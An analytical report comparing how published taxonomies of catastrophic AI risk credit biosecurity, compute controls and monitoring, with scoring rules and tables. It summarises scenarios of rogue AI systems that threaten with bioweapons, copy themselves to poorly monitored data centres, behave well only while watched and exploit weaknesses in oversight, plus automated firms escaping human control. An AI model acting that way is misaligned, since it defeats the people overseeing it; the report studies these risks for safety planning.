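# What Counts as Robust in Published Taxonomies of Catastrophic AI Risk

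## What makes a safety measure count as robust?

Since about 2020, researchers and institutions have published dozens of schemes that sort the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into categories. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 such schemes and draws 1,725 entries from them. Some entries concern everyday harms such as leaked personal data, and others concern catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to institutions on a comparable scale.

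People also use these schemes to decide what to do, and Slattery and colleagues argue that a full scheme helps companies and governments know where to place controls. A measure that helps under many headings looks worthwhile, and its supporters call it robust, meaning useful against many different threats. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it, a separate property.) But the number of headings a measure helps under depends on who drew them up, so the same measure can look robust in one scheme and specialised in another.

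Biosecurity, meaning measures against biological harm in the world, is a clear case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, concerns malicious people who use an AI system they can legitimately access to create a biological weapon. On that framing, biosecurity addresses one kind of misuse, with misuse meaning harm that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause.

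In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the funder Open Philanthropy described a Soviet weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of scientists, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which budgeted around $3 million a year for chemical and biological weapons. He also said that a hostile AI system might attack humanity with pathogens and rebuild afterwards, a scenario he admitted sounds closer to science fiction. A respirator that filters out 99% of airborne particles protects its wearer whichever of these attackers released the pathogen. Snyder-Beattie added that good defences might make biological weapons less attractive to a future AI system.

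Suppose one scheme has categories for biological, cyber, nuclear and economic harm, and another has categories for terrorists, states, hostile AI systems and accidents. The same biosecurity measures, such as respirators, help in one category of the first scheme and all four of the second. They help with accidents because pathogens also escape by mistake, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union.

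Published schemes have this problem too. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about 24 risks, with separate entries for "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". They acknowledge in a footnote that an AI system helping someone synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. They took the list from a repository that had assigned each risk only to its most relevant category. Under that rule, biosecurity gets credit for one category in the bioweapon case instead of two.

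In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) describe a deliberately useless scheme that divides harm into harm on prime-numbered days of the month and harm on all other days. They use it to show that a scheme can cover every possible case and still have no analytical value. Any safety measure that works at all works on both kinds of day, so working in both categories doesn't show that it is robust.

### Why breadth appeals to people who are unsure

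A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what means and through which steps. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a threat model for misuse must specify which capabilities the AI system has, what an attacker does with them, and what kinds of attacker might be involved. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as able as skilled people across most intellectual work.) A taxonomy is a published scheme that divides AI risks into categories. A measure is anything someone does to reduce a risk.

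Categories and threat models do not match one to one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) splits the biological danger from AI into two threat models: language models that supply information and planning help, and specialised biological design tools that help make novel agents. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could interrupt either, while monitoring chatbot conversations would apply only to the language models. In a taxonomy with a single "bioweapons" category, both measures would count the same. The number of categories a measure covers is therefore sometimes a poor proxy for the number of threat models it addresses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still lists scope and granularity (how finely to divide risks) among the field's open questions.

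Breadth appeals because people disagree about which threats are real or most pressing. When Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to name the three risks that worried them most, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, named by only 26.8%. Between 21% and 24% named each of power centralization, disinformation, loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. Severity ratings were also close, with the top five risks between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The researchers caution that the panel's probabilities summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, but the spread of belief is still informative for someone deciding how to hedge.

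Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, supply a reason to expect the disagreement to last. They set out five routes to a catastrophe, which they put at 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- takeover by a misaligned AGI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend
- malevolent use of an AGI that does what its controllers want
- preventive war by a state that fears a rival will get AGI first
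- a run of disruptions that weakens society until it collapses
- a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each behave as intended.

These hypotheses rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. Solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended, would by itself remove only the takeover risk, although aligned systems might help people deal with the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the risks may even be anti-correlated, because evidence that misaligned takeover is unrealistic could raise the probability of catastrophic misuse. Someone who had spent all their money on alignment would then have spent it on the wrong risk, just as misuse became more likely. A measure that helps against both risks avoids this problem.

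Whether a broad measure is better than a specialised one depends on how likely each threat is and how much harm each measure prevents. Suppose a funder thinks that exactly one of two threats, A and B, is real and that either would do the same damage. A specialised measure halves the harm from A and does nothing about B, while a broad measure cuts the harm from either by 30%. If the funder gives A a probability p, the specialised measure lowers expected harm by p × 50% and the broad measure lowers it by 30%. The specialised measure therefore lowers expected harm more only when p is above 60%. If the broad measure cut harm by just 5%, that threshold would fall to 10%.

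So covering many categories of risk is useful only if a measure has a large enough effect in each one. Judging whether these measures work requires evidence beyond a list of the categories they cover.

Some writers value a measure's independence from other measures, which is easy to confuse with breadth. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security. Its author favours measures that do some good when they succeed a little, do much more when they succeed a lot, and still help if everyone neglects the others. The playbook directs all four at misaligned AI, so a measure could be fully independent in this sense and still address only one category of risk in a taxonomy.

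### The three measures

Biosecurity here means physical and public-health defences. One example is DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences. Snyder-Beattie supports this screening, arguing that even an attacker with excellent instructions from an AI system has to obtain physical materials. Another example is protective equipment, such as the reusable respirators he recommends, which last about 20 years in storage. Biosecurity also includes pathogen surveillance, such as testing wastewater for viruses, even where an author calls it monitoring.

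Compute controls are limits, reporting duties or shut-off powers that apply to the chips and data centres AI needs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) mentions export controls on computing hardware and restrictions built into the hardware or its firmware.

Monitoring means continually observing AI systems, their users or their developers to detect harm. Shah and colleagues describe classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful, as a way to catch users seeking dangerous capabilities. They also propose monitoring the AI system itself, an approach modeled on computer security, where a firm may have to treat an employee as an untrusted insider.

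### Four ways of dividing the risks

In their 2023 overview, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, of the Center for AI Safety, sort catastrophic risks into four causes: people who intend harm (malicious use), competitive pressure (an AI race), accidents in complex organisations, and AI systems that people fail to control (rogue AIs).

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, also published a taxonomy in 2023, but they sorted risks by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the risk, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. A decision tree built on these questions yields six types of risk, from harms with no single accountable creator to weapons that states deploy.

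In a 2025 paper, Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and their colleagues at Google DeepMind grouped pathways to harm into four areas, based on the kind of mitigation that could address them. The areas are misuse, misalignment, mistakes that an AI system makes without realising the harm, and structural risks, which arise from competition or from interactions among many parties where no single one is at fault.

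*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is an example of the approach that traces a risk's pathway, the sequence of steps that leads from a hazard, through an event, to the harm.

### How the scoring works

None of the four schemes ranks measures by breadth. The rankings below come from applying a fixed set of rules to the four texts.

Each measure receives one of three codes in each category. It is *named* if the category's own recommendations propose it. It is *implied* if they do not, but a scenario described in the category contains a step that the measure would interrupt. Otherwise it is *absent*. Breadth then follows from a count:

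breadth = N / K

wider breadth = (N + I) / K

where N is the number of categories that name the measure, I the number that imply it, and K the number of categories in the scheme. A measure named in two categories out of six and implied in three more has a breadth of 33% and a wider breadth of 83%. A gap that large is a warning that most of the measure's apparent reach depends on the reader's inference and not on anything the scheme's authors proposed. Every category counts equally, although one could weight them by likelihood or severity instead.

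Some authors name a category and then exclude it from their scope. Shah and colleagues list four areas of risk but exclude mistakes and structural risks from their paper's scope. A measure they propose only for misuse and misalignment scores 2/4 (50%) across all four areas and 2/2 (100%) across the two they address. This report gives both figures in such cases. Shah and colleagues also warn that their list is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and do not cover everything, so counting the areas as categories gives the divisions more weight than they intended.

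Four boundary rules settle cases that would otherwise tilt the results:

- Compute-use reporting, a duty to tell a government about large uses of computing power, counts under both compute controls and monitoring. It regulates the use of chips, and it also lets an outsider watch developers. Such entries carry a mark, so that a reader can see which scores depend on them.
- One-off tests and audits do not count as monitoring. An evaluation before release ends when the model ships. Regular manual checks of a model's output do count, and Shah and colleagues include manual auditing of generated content among their methods of detection.
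- Removing biological knowledge from a model has its own entry. Hendrycks and colleagues place it under the heading "Biosecurity", next to wastewater testing and protective equipment, but it changes the model and leaves the outside world as it was. Shah and colleagues treat removal of a dangerous capability as a safeguard on the model, and report that it has so far proved technically elusive.
- Restricting access to models is noted but not ranked. Hendrycks and colleagues would have providers check who their customers are, and Shah and colleagues would limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Where a company cuts off a user who keeps setting off its monitors, the detection counts as monitoring and the cut-off as an access restriction.

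An invented category, "attacks on the food supply", illustrates the rules. In its scenario, a small group uses a single account to ask a commercial chatbot about wheat diseases over three weeks, orders gene fragments by post, and releases a fungus that destroys a harvest. Its three recommendations are to screen DNA orders, test every new model once before release, and remove data on plant pathogens from training sets.

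| Measure | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Named | The recommendations include DNA screening |
| Monitoring | Implied | Continuing observation of accounts could interrupt the three weeks of questions |
| Compute controls | Absent | No step in the scenario turns on access to chips or data centres |
| Removing biological knowledge | Named, reported separately | The recommendations include removing pathogen data |

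The test before release does not count toward monitoring because it happens only once. If the category also recommended that cloud companies report large training runs, compute controls would change from absent to named, monitoring would change from implied to named, and both would receive the mark.

Another reader could code some of this differently. Farmers and agronomists also ask about wheat diseases, so a sceptic might doubt that anyone monitoring the account would notice a threat, and code monitoring as absent. "Implied" requires a step that the text itself describes. Without that rule, someone could argue that compute controls are implied here because the chatbot runs in a data centre. But all AI runs on chips, so the same argument would make compute controls implied in every category of every scheme, and the code would distinguish nothing. The rule is defensible, but it disadvantages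 compute controls, which mostly take effect before the events that scenarios tend to describe.

Judgements like these are hard even for teams with a detailed codebook. Slattery and colleagues tried to code their 1,725 entries by who or what caused the harm, whether it was intended and when it occurred. They were able to code 86%. Another 136 entries did not contain enough information. Of the coded entries, 21% were labelled "Other" for who or what caused the harm, because the source was ambiguous or described an interaction between people and AI.

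One disputed code changes a measure's score by 25 percentage points in a scheme with four categories and by about 17 in a scheme with six. A one-category lead is therefore weak evidence that one measure is broader than another. If the lead depends on a passage that two careful readers could code differently, it is fair to treat the two measures as tied.

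## What looks robust when risks are sorted by cause?

Each of the four categories in the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues has its own type of cause. The cause is intentional for malicious use, environmental or structural for an AI race, accidental for organizational risks, and internal for rogue AIs, meaning that the danger starts inside the AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for these types. Slattery and colleagues also based a causal scheme on his 2016 taxonomy. Yampolskiy also divided risks by whether a system became dangerous before or after its release, but Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the causes. Hendrycks's later textbook introduces the same four categories in a chapter on catastrophic risks (AI Safety Book, *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*).

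Each category has a discussion of hazards, at least one fictional story, and a closing list of suggestions. Measures listed in the suggestions count as named, and those inferred from the hazard discussion or stories count as implied.

| Category | Cause | Closing suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Biosecurity; restricted access; research on anomaly detection; legal liability for developers |
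| AI race | Environmental or structural | Safety regulation; data documentation; human oversight of AI decisions; AI for cyberdefence; international coordination; public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Red teaming; evidence of safety before training; deployment procedures; publication reviews; response plans; internal audit and risk management; processes for important decisions; safe design principles; information security; a larger share of research on safety |
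| Rogue AIs | Internal | Avoiding the riskiest uses; an international off-switch; legal liability for cloud providers; research on control |

Malicious use covers bioterrorism, the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, mass persuasion, and governments or companies that use AI to entrench their power. The argument about bioterrorism depends on how many people are capable of it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and expect AI assistants to raise that number by orders of magnitude.

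In an AI race, competition pushes countries and companies to deploy systems before they are safe. Military leaders might believe that a weapons programme carries a 10% chance of human extinction, and that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Leaders who see war as a struggle for survival may accept the extinction risk. If their rivals reason the same way, everyone is in more danger than if all had held back.

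Organizational risks have their own category because disasters also happen without enemies or rivals. The space race had largely faded when the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, and the Soviet state ran Chernobyl without foreign competition. At OpenAI, researchers tidying their code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward used to train a model, and overnight the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text.

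Rogue AIs pursue goals that conflict with human interests. A system might satisfy a measurable stand-in for a goal without achieving the goal, as when an AI agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same three targets for points and never finished the race. Its goals might also drift over time. It might seek power because power helps with almost any task, or deceive the people who oversee it.

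### Biosecurity

Biosecurity is the first suggestion under malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend testing wastewater for pathogens, disinfecting air with far-UV light, and improving protective equipment. They do not recommend DNA-synthesis screening there, and mention it only when describing the hazard, where they warn that benchtop synthesis machines could let people avoid it. Biosecurity still counts as *named* in this category because of the physical defences.

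The category's story shows where those defences could help. A biotechnology start-up shares a model with approved researchers, someone leaks the full version, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus. The virus has a long incubation period and spreads unnoticed for months, infecting millions. Wastewater testing could detect it during that time. The story gives less reason to rely on controls on the purchase of materials, because the leaked model also helps the group get around legal and monitoring obstacles to buying what it needs.

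None of the suggestions for rogue AIs mentions biosecurity. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe a rogue AI that designs a contagious bioweapon, demonstrates it, and threatens to use it if people move against the system. Protective equipment and clean air would weaken that threat, so biosecurity is implied. Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described a more detailed version of the scenario, in which an AI system hacks humanoid robots, has them disperse several bioweapons, and then slowly rebuilds infrastructure under its own control.

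In a one-sentence scenario about the AI race, military leaders automate bioweapons research even though they expect a 10% chance of leaking a deadly pathogen. Protective equipment and early detection could limit such a release, so biosecurity is *implied* here too.

Organizational risks are harder to code. In the category's story, a company's chief risk officer warns that its safeguards are too weak for its next model. The other executives overrule her, she resigns, and terrorists later use the released model to break into government systems and steal nuclear and biological secrets. The story ends there, without anyone making or releasing a pathogen, so there is no step for a respirator or a wastewater test to interrupt. The category does describe a real release, the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people, but AI played no part in it, and Hendrycks and colleagues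 use it as an analogy for what might go wrong at an AI company. The code is therefore *absent*, although a more generous reader could choose *implied* based on either passage.

Removing biological knowledge from models has its own entry, separate from biosecurity. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it under malicious use, where they propose deleting biological data from training sets or removing the capability from finished general-purpose systems. They suggest it again under rogue AIs, where biological engineering is on a list of hidden abilities that researchers should learn to find and remove. Counting it as biosecurity would double biosecurity's breadth from one of the four risk categories to two.

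### Compute controls

Under malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues mention compute controls in one sentence of their suggestion on restricted access. That sentence covers hardware, firmware and export controls, which is enough for compute controls to count as *named*.

Under rogue AIs, they propose that countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and China build a shared off-switch that could rapidly deactivate AI systems worldwide. They do not specify whether the switch would act on chips, data centres or software, so it is doubtful whether it counts as a compute control. The category is coded as including a compute control because of their next suggestion, which is to make cloud companies legally liable for rogue agents running on their machines. This would give a company that found such an agent a reason to shut down the part of its system the agent was using. The suggestion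 targets a step they describe earlier in the category, in which a rogue AI copies itself to poorly monitored data centres to survive. They admit that it would do little against an AI system that could easily manipulate or bypass the monitors.

Hendrycks and colleagues make no suggestions about chips or data centres for either the AI race or organizational risks. The closest they come is a passage in the AI race about automated research, in which a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times faster than a person. That many copies would need a great deal of hardware, but they do not mention it, and the coding rule excludes arguments that rest only on the fact that AI runs on chips.

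The result for the AI race is odd because the overview argues for compute controls elsewhere. One of the frequently asked questions at the end is whether slowing AI development would require invasive global surveillance. The overview answers that governments could track the specialised chips, called GPUs, much as they track uranium, because only a few organisations can afford enough of them to build the most advanced systems. This compute control would target the pace of development, which is the concern of the race category. If the overview had included it among that category's suggestions, compute controls would score three out of four, with a mark because tracking GPU use is also a form of monitoring.

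By 2025 Hendrycks had moved compute controls close to the centre of his proposals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang sort the dangers into rival states, terrorists and loss of control. Against terrorists they recommend requiring a licence for every sale of a high-end chip and recording who receives it and any later transfer. Inspectors, aided by tamper-evident cameras in data centres, would check that chips were where their owners had declared. The chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays, to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, and shut down in the wrong country. Against rival states they recommend joint off-switches as one way to stabilise a standoff in which each side can sabotage the other's AI projects. They expect the standoff to prevent many losses of control as well. Under this classification, compute controls help with at least two of the three dangers, and arguably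 all three.

Protective equipment, by contrast, appears only at the end of their proposals against terrorism. They write that keeping dangerous AI from terrorists would give governments time to stockpile protective equipment. One reason is that they think attackers have the advantage in biology, since cures and defences against a new pathogen take a long time to develop. That argument applies more to vaccines than to respirators, which a government can buy before it knows what the pathogen will be.

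### Monitoring

Hendrycks and colleagues name monitoring most clearly under malicious use and rogue AIs. To counter malicious use, they call for research on anomaly detection that can spot unusual behaviour in computer systems or on internet platforms, even when attackers try to evade it. It could, for example, detect a new AI-driven disinformation campaign before it succeeds. For rogue AIs, they note that an off-switch would require more monitoring of how companies develop and run AI, and they call for research on detecting when a system has learned to exploit weaknesses in its own oversight. They also warn that an AI system might behave well only while people are watching, but the count does not measure whether monitoring works.

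The support in the AI race is weaker. One suggestion is for international agreements, standards or treaties on the "development, use, and monitoring" of AI. Another is for people to double-check important AI decisions, especially irreversible ones such as launching a nuclear weapon. Regular manual checks of a system's output count as monitoring under the rules, so either suggestion supports the code *named*. The cyberdefence suggestion also includes anomaly detection, but its purpose there is to detect intruders in computer networks, which falls outside the definition.

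Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give a reason to doubt that treaties would deliver this monitoring. They argue that a voluntary halt to AI development would fail because countries cannot verify each other's compliance, and each would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The 2023 overview had already recommended pairing agreements with verification and enforcement, which addresses part of the problem. The 2025 proposal relies more on coercion. Countries would spy on each other's projects and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

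Organizational risks offer the weakest support. Most of the ten suggestions are for tests, reviews or procedures that take place at a particular moment. One is that a company should have a plan for monitoring before it starts training a model. In another, red teams (outsiders hired to attack a system and expose its flaws) look for holes in the monitoring meant to prevent misuse, which assumes that the company already has some. A strict reader might not count either as a proposal for monitoring.

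Such a reader would still have to code monitoring as *implied*. In the category's story, the first sign of trouble is a news report that police have arrested a hacker who used the company's model against a large bank. A company that watched how customers used its model might have noticed before the police did. Monitoring could also play a part in the race category's story about automated warfare, where commanders gradually remove people from the chain of command and a system then retaliates against an attack that never happened.

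Monitoring therefore appears in all four categories, but only two of the codes are secure. If a reader rejected the passages in the other two, monitoring's breadth would fall from 100% to 50%, but its wider breadth would stay at 100%.

### Causes that feed one another

After treating the four causes separately, Hendrycks and colleagues explain how one can lead to another. A company under competitive pressure might save money on information security. Someone could then leak or steal one of its models, which could reach a person who wants to cause harm. This disaster would combine an AI race, an organizational failure and malicious use.

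The count undervalues measures that could break such chains. Information security appears only among the suggestions for organizational risks, so it would score one out of four. Yet in the bioterrorism story, better security at the start-up could have kept the model from the attacker, and was needed as much as respirators for the public. The count also undervalues safety regulation, which appears only under the AI race. A rule that forced every company to protect its models would also reduce leaks and the misuse that follows them.

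In another of their examples, an intense race and a weak safety culture lead researchers to mistake improvements in a model's general abilities for improvements in safety. Development speeds up, competitors respond, and less time remains to learn how to control the next system, so competition ends in a loss of control. Malicious people can also cause a loss of control on purpose. One month after GPT-4's release, an open-source project called ChaosGPT turned it into an agent with instructions to destroy humanity. The agent researched nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but achieved nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under malicious use, although a successful version would also have been a rogue AI.

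These connections can also make a measure less effective. If competition leads companies to build AI into power grids and other essential systems, switching it off may become so expensive that people refuse to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend keeping AI out of settings where a shutdown would be extremely expensive or impossible. Compute controls receive their code under rogue AIs because they provide a power to shut systems off. The value of that power depends partly on whether governments restrain the AI race, a category in which compute controls score nothing.

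*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives separate scores for autonomous misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competition, each a function of several factors. Three factors appear in all four functions. The organizational and competitive scores differ in only one factor, which is organizational vulnerability in the first and competitive or deployment pressure in the second. If the functions are roughly right, a measure that reduces a shared factor could lower every score, whichever category its supporters put it in. The scores are schematic and uncalibrated, so they cannot show how large the effect would be. The paper also notes that a factor left out of a function may still be relevant. Similarly, the code *absent* means that the overview does not include a measure, not that the measure would fail.

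Because the causes overlap, an author has some freedom in choosing how many categories to use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also sorts risks by cause, with the stated aim of understanding where to intervene, but its only categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists two other schemes with three categories, one of which has malfunctions where the other has rogue AI.

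Merging the AI race and organizational risks into one systemic category, without changing any suggestions, would raise the score for compute controls from 50% to 67% and for biosecurity from 25% to 33%. Merging organizational accidents with rogue AIs, as two kinds of malfunction, would produce the same figures.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rearranged the causes more thoroughly. They describe three ways people could lose control of AI: structurally, as society hands over more and more decisions; intentionally, when someone releases a dangerous agent; or by accident, when automated research outpaces its safeguards. Three of the four causes that each defined a category in 2023 had thus become routes into a single category, loss of control, by 2025.

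### Measures that concentrate power

Hendrycks and colleagues list concentration of power under malicious use, and it could result from attempts to prevent the other dangers in that category. Governments afraid of bioterrorism, uncontrolled agents and disinformation might watch their populations closely and restrict powerful AI to a trusted minority. That might reduce what the paper calls "bottom-up" misuse by citizens, but it would make "top-down" misuse by the state easier. Past totalitarian governments needed millions of people to run their surveillance, and many were vulnerable when a dictator died. With AI, a regime could run its surveillance with far fewer people and keep its leadership going after the dictator's death.

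Monitoring can therefore reduce one kind of malicious use while increasing another, and a single code for the whole category can't show both effects. Splitting malicious use into bottom-up and top-down misuse would give five categories. Monitoring would help in four and might do harm in the fifth. The formula has no negative codes, so monitoring would score 80%, the same as a measure that helped in four categories and had no effect in the fifth.

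Hendrycks and colleagues respond by calling for a balance. In their ideal scenario, monitoring stays at the minimum needed to make the risks negligible, and nobody can use it to suppress dissent. They do not explain how a government would determine that minimum. People who fear a pandemic and people who fear a police state would probably set it at different levels.

Compute controls have a similar drawback. Relatively few organisations own the data centres, computing power and data that AI depends on, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that those in control could use AI to spread propaganda and silence critics. Limits on who can buy chips would reduce the number of owners further. In their answers to common questions, they defend tracking GPUs as less intrusive than tracking people. That is probably true, but critics of the controls object mainly to their effect on who owns the chips. Hendrycks,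 Schmidt and Wang report the claim that export controls on chips would concentrate power and could lead to a single world government. They reject the critics' wider programme of removing all restrictions on AI as neither credible nor coherent from a national security perspective, but they do not answer the point about power separately. They do oppose another kind of concentration, a government project to win a monopoly on advanced AI, because they expect rival countries to attack it before it succeeds.

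Respirators and far-UV lamps give their owners very little power over anyone else. In their biosecurity suggestions, Hendrycks and colleagues warn about dual use only for AI biodefence tools, such as better systems for biological monitoring.

Restricting access to AI models is not in the ranking, but it also appears in all four categories. Under malicious use, the overview suggests controlling access through cloud services and checking customers' identities. Its suggestions on the AI race begin by calling for limits on access to powerful systems. Under organizational risks, companies should avoid releasing their most powerful models openly, and under rogue AIs, the off-switch would depend on identity checks. Monitoring and restricted access have the greatest reach of any measures in the overview, and they are also the two that could help entrench a totalitarian government. This is probably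 not a coincidence, because a general power to watch or exclude any user works against many threats, and a government could also use it against dissidents.

### The case for broad measures

Hendrycks and colleagues end their discussion of how the causes interact by arguing that it is time for broad measures, including many of the social and organisational ones in their overview. People who worry about human extinction have usually favoured targeted measures, such as technical research on controlling AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that power concentration, disinformation, cyberattacks and automation already cause harm, and that AI could make each of them bad enough to end in a permanent catastrophe. They say that ignoring the smaller harms would make them seem normal and let society drift into greater danger. They add that society is becoming more willing to act on many kinds of AI risk.

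By "broad" they mean measures that deal with less extreme harms and affect extinction risk indirectly. A measure can be broad in this sense without helping in many categories. A better safety culture at AI companies would qualify, since it prevents everyday accidents as well as disasters, but they recommend it mainly under organizational risks. Their argument supports paying attention to many kinds of harm at once, which a government could do with a collection of specialised measures. It gives no particular reason to prefer a single measure that works in every category, and they do not compare how much risk broad and targeted measures would remove for the same money.

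Their remark about the international off-switch comes closer to a claim of robustness. A successful switch would need more transparency about AI development, more monitoring, and checks on who is using AI systems. They conclude that building it would also create infrastructure for reducing other risks. A switch without that infrastructure would help only in an emergency, whereas identity checks could deter terrorists and monitoring could reveal a reckless company even if no government ever used the switch.

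### The scores

| Measure | Malicious use | AI race | Organizational risks | Rogue AIs | Breadth | Wider breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Named | Implied | Absent | Implied | 25% | 75% |
| Compute controls | Named | Absent | Absent | Named | 50% | 50% |
| Monitoring | Named | Named | Named | Named | 100% | 100% |
| Removing biological knowledge (reported separately) | Named | Absent | Absent | Named | 50% | not scored |

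Monitoring covers the most risk categories, whether we count only recommendations or scenarios as well. Its lead over compute controls in the recommendations-only count would disappear if a strict reader rejected its codes for the AI race and organizational risks. In the same count, compute controls lead biosecurity by one category, which is close enough to treat as a tie. When scenarios also count, biosecurity leads compute controls by one category, but that lead depends on a single sentence about a leaked pathogen.

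The table also gives the four categories equal weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider them equally dangerous. They think the most likely route to an existential catastrophe is that countries and companies fail to cooperate and their AI races continue. If the AI race had a weight of 40% and the other categories 20% each, breadth would fall to 40% for compute controls and 20% for biosecurity. Monitoring would stay at 100%, but 60% of its score would come from its two weakest codes.

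## What looks robust when risks are sorted by who is accountable?

Hendrycks and colleagues put AI systems that escape human control in a separate category. Critch and Russell sort risks only by human accountability, so an AI system with dangerous goals can fall under several of their types, which affects how well measures against it score.

They also cover any harm on the scale of a whole society, from a wave of unemployment to human extinction, rather than only catastrophes. Most of their fictional stories end with far fewer than a million deaths.

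### The decision tree

The tree starts from the condition that AI has harmed a society. Up to five yes-or-no questions then lead to one of six types.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Next question |
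| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Next question |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | Next question |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Type 6: state weaponization |

The 2010 "flash crash" illustrates diffusion of responsibility. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by over $1 trillion within minutes. In a fictional example, employers and police both use a free algorithm that predicts whether someone will be arrested. People with a bad prediction struggle to find work, some steal to get by, and their arrests make the next predictions worse.

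In the second type, a single team makes something and expects it to have little effect. In one story, an open-source chatbot often advises stressed users to "get some distance from their stressors". More than half of people aged 20 to 30 come to use it, whole groups of friends receive the same advice, and many leave their jobs or colleges together. An earlier trial hadn't revealed this effect because it didn't include groups of friends.

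Products that turn out worse than expected have ambitious, well-meaning creators. In one story, a technology company gives a billion people an email assistant that improves with use. Users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, so it drifts towards advice that makes them secretive and quick to take offence. In a companion story, governments adopt a mediation tool that settles small disputes but makes their treaties ever more complicated. They come to depend on it, and trade declines while wars become more frequent.

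Willful indifference means the creators know about the danger and carry on. A company called X-corp gains users because its automated testing system has learned to create problems that only X-corp's products solve. Employees complain, and one arranges an outside audit, but the auditors can't understand the system and find no fault.

Critch and Russell offer no stories for criminal weaponization because they think it is easy to imagine, but they mention delivery drones converted to carry explosives and a therapy program altered to cause trauma. Their main concern under state weaponization is that drone warfare could escalate into mass killing.

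The tree follows the logic of fault trees, which engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system might fail. The root of a fault tree is the failure to avoid, and each fork tests a condition, such as whether a part is working. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, the end points do too. Each fork in Critch and Russell's tree is a yes-or-no question, so every harm to a society must fall into one of the six types. They criticise Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy for not covering every possibility, because it presumed that a system's creators share a single intention.

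When he announced the paper, Critch wrote that he hoped it would make a good case for using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks. But exhaustiveness is a weaker guarantee here than it sounds, because the first type covers every case without a clearly accountable creator, and the paper describes it as a hedge in case the other five are not exhaustive.

The tree is also not easy to apply, even though it is exhaustive. In Hendrycks and colleagues' bioterrorism story, a start-up's model leaks. The start-up intended no harm, so a literal reading of the tree's questions puts the story under type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the founders expected. But the discussion of type 5 covers technology that falls into the hands of people who want to cause trouble, and most readers would probably put the story there.

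Critch and Russell use a joke taxonomy of prime-numbered days to concede that covering every case is not enough. They say a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. The best evidence that theirs reveals something new is a story about a catastrophe that nobody in particular causes.

### The production web

Researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing companies use it to build software that assists managers. The managers discover that the software can do almost all their work. Within a few years, software and robots can do nearly any job faster and more cheaply than people. Living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Companies that keep human workers can't match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close.

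Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then begin to form a closed loop that can make almost anything without outside input. Each pursues a mix of profit, size, market share and status, goals its software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors find few records a person could read, and even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

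By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on these companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out. In the best ending, people manage a shutdown and live through decades of hardship, possibly including famine. In the worst, they go to war with the companies or die out before organising a defence.

In the story, competition leads each company to hand more decisions to software because its rivals have done so, and to prefer automated trading partners because they respond faster. Harm can result without anyone intending it or even making an unusual mistake.

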